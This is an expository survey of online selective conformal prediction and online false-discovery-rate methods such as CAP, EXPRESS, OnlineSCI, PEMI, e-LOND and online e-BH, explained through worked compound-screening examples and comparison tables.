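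Conformal methods can aim for conditional coverage by choosing suitable calibration cases, without calculating any distribution. Suppose a laboratory examines compounds one at a time. It selects a compound if the predicted activity is at least 5, and it lowers this threshold by 2 after each selection. It later learns the true activity of every compound.

An obvious choice is to calibrate on past compounds that meet the current threshold, but this method can treat two orders of the same data differently, even though the original data are exchangeable and both orders are therefore equally likely. Suppose the threshold starts at 5 and the predictions arrive in the order 6, 2, 4. The laboratory selects the 6, which lowers the threshold to 3, so it also selects the 4 and calibrates it on the 6. If the 6 and the 4 had come in the opposite order, the laboratory would have rejected the 4, kept the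 threshold at 5, and selected the 6 without using the 4 as a calibration case.

Bao, Huo and colleagues (2024) added a second condition in *CAP* ("calibration after adaptive pick"). CAP uses a past case from step s for calibration only if the rule at step s would have made the same decision about the new case as it made about the past one. The rule at step 1 selects a 6 but not a 4, so CAP no longer calibrates the 4 on the 6. They stated a theorem that choosing past cases this way guarantees both selection-conditional coverage and FCR control.

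The simpler choice is enough if the threshold can only rise. Any compound that meets today's threshold would then have met all earlier ones, so the order of the selected compounds doesn't matter.

### The error and its repair

Sale and Ramdas (2025), in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction*, showed that the theorem was false. If the predictions are 6, 4 and 7 and the thresholds are 5, 3 and 1, the laboratory selects all three compounds. CAP calibrates the 7 on both earlier compounds, because the rule at step 1 selects both a 6 and a 7, and the rule at step 2 selects both a 4 and a 7. If the 4 and the 7 are exchanged, the laboratory still selects all three, but the new compound is the 4. The rule at step 1 selects a 6 but not a 4, so CAP drops the 6 and calibrates the 4 on the 7 alone.

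The method ranks the new compound's error among three errors in the first order and among two in the second. The proof of conformal prediction requires the same group of errors in both orders, because only then is the new error equally likely to take any rank. The 2024 rule required that each calibration case could swap places with the new case, but it didn't require the rest of the calibration set to stay the same after the swap.

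Sale and Ramdas's repair, called EXPRESS, uses a past case j only if the current rule would select it and every earlier rule would have treated it like the new case:

S_t(X_j) × Π_i 1{S_i(X_j) = S_i(X_t)} = 1.

S_i(X) is the decision that the rule at step i makes about a case with features X, and the product is over all earlier steps. In the example, EXPRESS calibrates the 7 on the 6 and excludes the 4. If the 6 and the 7 swap places, the group stays the same. For decision-driven rules, Sale and Ramdas prove coverage given the whole sequence of earlier selections, which also controls the FCR.

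*Online Selective Conformal Inference* (Sale and Ramdas, 2025, peer-reviewed version) describes a simulation with ten calibration cases from before the run, 20 more from the run and a tolerated miss rate of 40%. Cases with larger features have larger errors, and the early selection rules favour small features. The last case is selected, whatever its features, if the earlier rules selected more than 16 cases. This happens mainly in runs where small features came early, so calibrating on all past cases tends to make the last interval too narrow. Among the existing ways to choose calibration cases, the only one that met the target was to use just the data from before the run.

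EXPRESS also met the target, but about 17.7% of its intervals were infinite. A finite interval needs only two calibration cases at a 40% target miss rate but nine at 10%, so infinite intervals would be more common with the lower target. In a longer simulation with 200 online steps, the share of infinite intervals kept increasing, because each step adds another decision on which the cases have to agree.

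Sale and Ramdas propose two variants to reduce this problem. The first compares only the decisions at the last k steps and uses only cases from those steps and from before the run. The second reports the overlap of two intervals, one based on data from before the run and the other from EXPRESS. At step t, the pre-run interval has a tolerated miss rate of α/√t, and the EXPRESS interval has the rest of α. At step 400 with α = 0.1, the pre-run interval has a tolerated miss rate of 0.005, so it is finite only if at least 199 pre-run cases satisfy the current selection rule. The second variant therefore helps most when many pre-run cases satisfy that rule.

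Bao, Huo and colleagues (2025) revised their method in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* version of *CAP*. They replaced the pick rule and added the condition that the rest of the calibration set must stay the same when two cases swap places. The new rule is close to EXPRESS but requires agreement only at earlier steps whose cases the current rule would select, so it keeps every calibration case that EXPRESS keeps, and sometimes more. They say the two methods share their main idea but differ in derivation. They also report that the new rule is conservative and sometimes gives infinite intervals, and they recommend the simpler choice for thresholds that only rise or eventually stop changing.

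CAP also covers rules that compare a new case with the average or a quantile of past scores. For these rules, coverage given selection is exact, but the FCR bound is weak. With a quantile rule, 10,000 cases in total and 5,000 selections, the published constants only limit the FCR to about 26% when the target is 10%.

### Updating the threshold only at selected steps

All these calibration methods need exchangeable data. Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the sets after each miss, works without it, and a user can run it on the selected steps alone. The bound on its miss rate then depends on the number of selections instead of the number of steps. If a user selects 5% of 10,000 predictions, the bound is the one for 500 steps, which allows a miss rate of up to 46% at Gibbs and Candès's settings.

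OnlineSCI, the method of Humbert and colleagues, builds on this idea. It updates λ only when a step is selected, using the usual rule but with a step size that shrinks as selections accumulate. As before, a larger λ means smaller sets.

For arbitrary sequences, the FCP is bounded on every run, not just on average. Unselected steps don't change λ, so the bound for rolling risk control applies with the number of selections replacing the number of steps. With a threshold range of width 1, a constant step size of 0.05 and a 10% target, the FCP is at most 31% after 100 selections and 12.1% after 1,000. Step sizes that shrink over time give different limits.

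For random data, Humbert and colleagues study the instantaneous error rate, which is the chance that a selected prediction misses, given everything observed so far. Controlling this rate is stricter than selection-conditional coverage, which could average a 20% miss rate after some histories with 0% after others. Under regularity conditions, the instantaneous rate approaches α at a known speed for independent data. Humbert and colleagues also study an autoregressive time series. The shrinking steps matter because with a constant step size the chance of a miss never settles. The results still hold if the user retrains the prediction model at every step.

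OnlineSCI lets the selection depend on the set itself, as LORD-CI does. A user can select only intervals below a certain length, or only those that lie entirely above some value. But if λ falls so low that no set qualifies, the method stops, because λ can't rise again without selections. For such rules, Humbert and colleagues' high-probability bound includes a chance of failure that they show is unavoidable.

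OnlineSCI was tested on electricity prices with a 10% target for the share of selected forecasts that missed. A forecast was selected only when the previous price was below a fixed level. With the ordinary update, applied at every step, far more than 10% of the selected forecasts missed. OnlineSCI kept the share close to 10%.

### Comparing whole orders of the data

CAP and EXPRESS exchange cases with one another and discard those that fail their tests. Zheng and Jin (2026), in *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules*, instead reorder the entire sequence. Their method, PEMI, works as follows:

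1. Suppose the new case has a particular outcome y.
2. List the possible orders of all the cases, including the new one.
3. Keep the orders in which the rule selects the last case.
4. Find the share of these orders in which the last case's error is at least as large as the new case's error would be under y.
5. Include y in the prediction set if this share is above α.

In the laboratory's first sequence, 6, 2 and 4, both EXPRESS and the revised CAP leave the 4 without any calibration cases, so its interval is infinite. PEMI considers all six orders. The rule selects the last compound in five of them: the 4 is last in two, the 6 in two and the 2 in one. Suppose the errors of the 6 and the 2 were 3 and 1 units. If the 4 had an error above 3, only the two orders that end with the 4 would have a last error that large, and 2/5 is not above a tolerated miss rate of 40%. The interval therefore extends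 3 units on either side of the prediction. (With a 10% target, three compounds would still be too few for a finite interval.)

The method works because exchangeability makes all orders equally likely, so the orders that lead to selection are equally likely given selection. This guarantees coverage for any selection rule, including rules that react to earlier outcomes. Controlling the FCR requires further conditions, as the example of the user who stopped after a wrong prediction shows.

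Listing every order is impossible for more than a few cases, so PEMI can use a random sample of orders. The coverage guarantee holds for any sample size, but a small sample can give infinite prediction sets. With a 10% target, a finite set requires at least nine sampled orders that lead to selection, so if only 1% of orders do, the user needs to sample about 900 on average. When the selection rule depends on outcomes, the method must also repeat the check for each possible outcome y, although Zheng and Jin give shortcuts for several common rules.

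On drug discovery data, they report valid coverage under every rule they tested and finite sets from only a few labelled cases. They found that methods based on adaptive conformal inference could be sensitive to their settings.

### Assumptions, guarantees and widths

| Method | Data | Selection rule | Guarantee | Outcomes needed | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LORD-CI with conformal intervals | exchangeable | decision-driven; extra selections never prevent later ones | FCR at most α | only from before the run | wide when selections are rare |
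| CAP, revised | independent, one distribution | decision-driven | selection-conditional coverage and FCR | all past cases | sometimes infinite |
| EXPRESS | exchangeable | decision-driven | selection-conditional coverage and FCR | all past cases | infinite at least as often as revised CAP |
| OnlineSCI | arbitrary | may use the past and the current set | FCP approaches α as selections accumulate | each selected case | varies with recent misses |
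| OnlineSCI, second guarantee | random, with regularity conditions | as above, with limits | instantaneous error rate approaches α | each selected case | near the best possible in some settings |
| PEMI | exchangeable | any | selection-conditional coverage; FCR for some rules | all past cases | infinite less often than EXPRESS in tests |

Bao and colleagues use one simulated run with a 10% target error rate to show how ignoring selection can raise the error rate. Ordinary conformal intervals missed 20.95% of the selected outcomes, LORD-CI missed 1.59% and CAP missed 7.62%. CAP's intervals were the shortest of the three. The 2024 preprint and the 2025 article give identical figures although the selection rule changed between them, so it isn't clear that the 7.62% describes the revised rule.

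LORD-CI looks better in a simulation by Sale and Ramdas with 1,500 online steps. Its intervals were the widest at first, but by the end their median length was similar to that of the other methods, including a variant of EXPRESS and adaptive conformal inference. The selection rule probably explains much of this, because it selected each case with a probability of at least one half. The error levels could therefore average at least half the target, whereas they can average only a tenth of it for a user who selects one prediction in ten.

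## How are false discoveries limited when each selection is made on arrival?

Online testing rules limit false discoveries by setting a standard of evidence for each new case, which loosens as more cases meet it. Selecting a case is itself the decision here, such as sending a compound to the laboratory or releasing a model's answer without review. An error is a selected case that isn't good enough, whereas the false coverage rate counts selected cases whose prediction sets miss the true value. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of selections that are errors, counted as zero if nothing is selected. The rules below keep the FDR or a close relative of it at or below a chosen level α, but they require past and new cases to be comparable.

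### A p-value for "not good enough"

Suppose a laboratory wants compounds with an activity above 5. A model predicts the activity of each new compound, and the laboratory has measured 49 other compounds that the model wasn't trained on. A new compound arrives with a predicted activity of 8. The laboratory counts the past compounds that had predictions of 8 or more but turned out to be too weak. If there were two, the conformal p-value is

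p = (1 + 2)/(49 + 1) = 0.06.

The 1 in each bracket stands for the new compound. A low p-value means that few weak compounds have looked this promising.

The guarantee follows from ranking all 50 compounds. The weak ones come first, from the highest prediction to the lowest, and the active ones come after them. If the compounds are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 50 places. If it is weak and its p-value is at most 0.06, it must be in one of the first three. The chance that the new compound is weak and has a p-value of at most 0.06 is therefore at most 3/50, or 6%.

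A weak compound can still have more than a 6% chance of a p-value of at most 0.06. If only a tenth of compounds are weak, that chance could be as high as 60%. The guarantee also doesn't limit the FDR. If the laboratory tests 1,000 compounds and selects the 100 with p-values of at most 0.06, 60 of those 100 could be false leads.

### Why the batch procedure withdraws selections

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the usual way to control the FDR in a batch of m cases. It finds the largest k for which at least k p-values are at or below kα/m, and selects the cases with those p-values. Jin and Candès combined it with conformal p-values in 2023 and called the method conformal selection.

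As *A Conformal Selection Framework for Individual Treatment Beneficiaries with Auxiliary External Data* (2026) explains, a clinic can calculate a patient's p-value on arrival because the p-value depends only on that patient and the calibration data. But the Benjamini–Hochberg step needs the whole batch.

Running the procedure again after each arrival doesn't solve this. Let α = 0.1, and suppose the first three p-values are 0.06, 0.20 and 0.02. After the first, the limit is 0.1, so the laboratory selects that compound. With two compounds, it needs either one p-value of at most 0.05 or two of at most 0.1. It has neither, so it withdraws the selection. With three compounds, two p-values are below the limit of 0.067 for two selections, so it selects the first compound again and adds the third. By then the laboratory may have started an expensive experiment and abandoned it.

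The p-values also depend on one another because they share calibration data. Suppose 5% of all compounds are weak but have predictions of 8 or more. There is an 8% chance that the 49 past compounds include none of these. If so, every new compound with a prediction of 8 or more gets the lowest possible p-value, 0.02, and the laboratory may make many false selections at once.

### Earning back the error budget

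Online rules avoid withdrawing selections by setting a test level α_t for each case before its p-value arrives, then selecting the case if p_t ≤ α_t. LORD++, a standard rule of this kind, keeps the sum of its levels within α times the number of selections, the same limit as LORD-CI. In LORD++, the level also determines whether the case is selected, so each selection makes later selections easier.

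LORD++ needs each p-value to remain valid given the earlier decisions, which shared calibration data can prevent. A simpler rule, LOND, sets

α_t = αγ_t(R_{t−1} + 1),

where R_{t−1} is the number of selections so far and the γ_t are fixed weights that add up to at most 1. LOND works if the p-values are independent or have a certain kind of positive dependence. For arbitrary dependence, the usual correction divides each level by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/t. At step 1,000, this makes the level about 7.5 times smaller.

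### E-values and e-LOND

Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, avoid this correction by replacing p-values with e-values, non-negative statistics that average at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, so that large values count against it. For selection, the hypothesis is that the case isn't good enough. Since that is itself random, the condition becomes

E[E_t × 1{case t is not good enough}] ≤ 1.

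For example, let E_t be 20 if the conformal p-value is at most 0.05, and 0 otherwise. The chance that a case is bad and has such a p-value is at most 5%, so the expected value above is at most 20 × 0.05 = 1.

Their rule, e-LOND, uses LOND's levels and selects a case if E_t ≥ 1/α_t. The following run uses α = 0.1 and weights γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)), which are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on:

| Step | Selections before | Level α_t | Threshold 1/α_t | E-value | Selected? |
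|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.050 | 20 | 30 | yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0.033 | 30 | 25 | no |
| 3 | 1 | 0.017 | 60 | 80 | yes |
| 4 | 2 | 0.015 | 67 | 55 | no |
| 5 | 2 | 0.010 | 100 | 0 | no |

The thresholds rise because the weights shrink, but each selection slows the rise. Without the selection at step 3, the threshold at step 4 would have been 100.

If the rule selects case t, then α_t E_t ≥ 1, so a false selection adds at most α_t E_t to the count of false selections. Its contribution to the share of false selections after T steps is therefore at most αγ_t E_t × (R_{t−1} + 1)/R_T. The ratio (R_{t−1} + 1)/R_T is at most 1, because R_T includes case t and all earlier selections. The expected contributions of the bad cases then sum to at most α Σ γ_t, which is at most α. The proof bounds each case's contribution separately, so the result holds however the e-values depend on one another.

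Fischer, Xu and Ramdas (2024) strengthened this result in *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure*, proving that the highest share of false selections at any point in the run is also at most α in expectation. The laboratory can therefore stop whenever it likes, for instance after its hundredth selection. An FDR guarantee for each fixed step wouldn't cover a stopping time that depends on the results.

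Testing with e-values can waste evidence, however, because an e-value just below its threshold does not lead to a discovery. Xu and Ramdas tested their rules on selecting compounds that bind to an HIV protein, with a target FDR of 50%. Plain e-LOND found the fewest compounds because their conformal e-values were almost always slightly too small. A randomized version, which multiplies each threshold by a uniform random number between 0 and 1, found the most. An e-value at 90% of its original threshold then passes with 90% probability. The FDR guarantee still holds, but two compounds with the same evidence may get different decisions.

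### Returning to earlier candidates

The rule applies strict standards to early cases because it has made few selections by then. If the laboratory keeps its unselected compounds, it can reconsider them after making more selections. Fischer and colleagues developed procedures that allow this but never withdraw a selection. They call a change from unselected to selected "accept-to-reject", because selecting a case means rejecting the hypothesis that it isn't good enough.

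Their online e-BH procedure finds the largest k such that at least k cases so far satisfy E_i ≥ 1/(kαγ_i), and selects those cases. In the run above, the thresholds for k = 1 are 20, 60 and 120 at the first three steps. For k = 3 they are 6.7, 20 and 40, and all three e-values pass. At step 3, the procedure therefore selects the third compound and also the second, which it didn't select at step 2. At step 4 it adds the fourth, whose threshold for k = 4 is 50. The e-value of zero at step 5 doesn't change the selections, because a new arrival can't raise the thresholds of earlier cases. Online e-BH always selects at least the cases that e-LOND selects.

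Liu, Xi and colleagues apply the p-value version of this procedure to conformal p-values in *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025). The method selects the cases with p_i ≤ kαγ_i, again for the largest possible k, and receives no feedback on whether its selections were right. Conformal p-values don't meet the conditions of the procedure's general theorem, so Liu and colleagues prove separately that the FDR stays at or below α at every fixed step. Their proof assumes independent draws from one source, or a form of exchangeability, and they warn that the guarantee doesn't hold when the data shift.

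In a recruitment test with a 20% target, the proposed method found about 80% of the qualified candidates among the first 200 applicants, while the comparison method found about 10%. The comparison was weak because the comparison method required a p-value of at most 0.002 for the first applicant and about 0.0003 for the 200th. With 400 calibration cases, even an applicant who ranked above every unqualified one could get a p-value that low only through random tie-breaking.

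Liu and colleagues also used the method to decide which of a language model's trivia answers to accept. The average share of bad answers among those accepted stayed below each target at all four checkpoints. But returning to earlier cases has little value when a user is waiting for an answer.

### Using outcomes to recover budget

*Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) studies selections whose outcomes become known later, such as a diabetes prediction that a doctor confirms. LORD++ counts every test against the limit on false discoveries because any case might be bad. If a case turns out to be good, selecting it could not have been a false discovery, so the paper's method stops counting that test.

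Suppose the laboratory has made 20 selections with α = 0.1, and its test levels so far add up to 2.0. This is the limit (0.1 × 20), so LORD++ cannot assign a positive level to the next test. If 1.2 of the 2.0 was used to test compounds that proved active, subtracting those levels from the total makes 1.2 available for later tests.

Lu and colleagues also add a refund to SAFFRON, a relative of LORD++ that charges only for p-values above a cutoff, and charges double for them when the cutoff is 0.5. If outcomes are known only for selected cases, the refund still helps LORD++ but not SAFFRON, because SAFFRON never charged for the low p-values that led to selection. In simulations, delaying the outcomes by 10 or 100 steps gradually reduced the gains.

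Observed outcomes can also make the p-values of bad cases independent. Lu and colleagues rank each new case among the bad cases known so far, then add it to that group if it turns out to be bad. If the bad cases are exchangeable given the good ones, a new bad case is equally likely to take any rank, whatever the earlier ranks were, so the p-values of bad cases are independent. The method allows the good cases to change over time, but it requires the outcome of every case, selected or not, before the next one arrives. A laboratory would therefore have to test all its compounds, which selection is meant to avoid.

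They tested the refunds on four datasets with a target FDR of 30%. The table gives the average share of good cases that each method found among 1,000:

| Task | Good cases in the data | LORD++ with feedback | SAFFRON with feedback | LORD++ | SAFFRON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidates | 69% | 30.8% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Diabetes risk | 50% | 16.3% | 12.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| High income | 25% | 12.6% | 15.1% | 0.1% | 3.1% |
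| Noisy aircraft wings | 60% | 68.4% | 49.9% | 1.2% | 13.6% |

The measured FDR was at most 22.8%. Refunds explain only part of the gain, because the feedback methods also used past outcomes to choose the best of three prediction models at each step, while LORD++ and SAFFRON used one at random. In a simulation where all the methods used the same model, feedback still improved both rules substantially.

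The versions in the table have no proven guarantee with conformal p-values. Lu and colleagues prove one only for "safe" versions, which gain new budget only from selections that turn out to be false. This keeps the levels from depending on decisions about good cases but makes the rules conservative. The guarantee also covers only the marginal FDR, which is the expected number of false selections divided by the expected number of selections. Control of the FDR itself remains an open problem in this setting.

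### Cases that arrive in groups

Patients from different hospitals may not be exchangeable, even if patients within each hospital are. *Conformal Selection for Hierarchical Streaming Data* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates two e-values for each new case. The first depends on how the case ranks among past bad cases from its own group. With 199 such cases and a cutoff of 1%, this e-value is 100 if at most one of them ranks above the new case, and 0 otherwise. The second compares the new case with one randomly chosen bad case from each other group.

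A weighted average of two e-values is also an e-value, so online e-BH can use the average directly. If outcomes arrive after each decision, Sun and colleagues instead use randomized e-LOND, which makes each decision immediately. Both methods assume that the groups are exchangeable and that their order of appearance doesn't depend on the cases. The second assumption would fail if one hospital sent its most serious cases first.

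### When errors vary in size

A yes/no error treats a false lead that wastes a day the same as one that wastes a year. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, replace it with a loss L between 0 and 1, which counts only if the user acts on the prediction. They define a risk-adjusted e-value as a non-negative statistic E with E[L × E] ≤ 1. If L is 1 for a bad case and 0 for a good one, this is the condition used above.

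They control two kinds of risk. The marginal deployment risk is the expected loss per arriving case, counting unused predictions as zero. For a limit α, their rule uses a prediction if

(1 + total loss of the calibration cases that looked at least as safe)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where n is the number of calibration cases. This is the same budget as in batch conformal risk control, and Bai and Jin show that the two rules make the same decisions. The rule needs only the calibration data and the new case, so it also works on arrival. But if a hospital uses only one prediction in ten, an average loss of 0.05 per patient could mean 0.5 per prediction used.

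The selective deployment risk is the expected average loss per prediction used, which corresponds to the FDR. Bai and Jin control it with e-BH, which needs the whole batch, so their procedure can't control this risk on arrival as it stands. The proof of e-LOND would still hold with the loss L in place of the yes/no error, provided each risk-adjusted e-value is available when its case arrives. But the resulting procedure could detect far fewer good cases, because Bai and Jin's e-values for the selective risk are designed for a batch.

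All these online methods require the user to choose α in advance. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (Zhu and Simeone, 2026) lets the user choose α after seeing the data, but only for a batch. The method estimates the share of false selections in each possible set, and the true share divided by the estimate is at most 1 on average.

### An expected share and a bound for any sequence

An FDR of 10% is an average over possible calibration sets and new cases. It would allow one laboratory in ten to make only false selections if none of the other nine made any. The guarantee also depends on the new compounds resembling the old ones. If a new supplier sends weak compounds that the model scores too highly, most selections may be false, and without outcomes the laboratory won't find out.

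A conformal controller's long-run risk bound holds for any sequence of compounds. If the loss is 1 for a false selection and 0 otherwise, not selecting a compound is a fallback that always has zero loss, so the laboratory needs to learn only the outcomes of the compounds it selects. With a target of 1% and a constant of 11, it makes at most 111 false selections among 10,000 arrivals. But if it selects only 200 compounds, more than half of them could be false, because the bound limits errors per arrival, not per selection.

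No rule that ever selects anything can limit the share of false selections on every sequence. If all the compounds are weak, the first selection is false and the share stays at 100% from then on. An FDR rule can still meet its target in this case because runs without selections count as error-free, as with the FCR. Exchangeability allows the rule to keep the probability of selecting anything at or below α.
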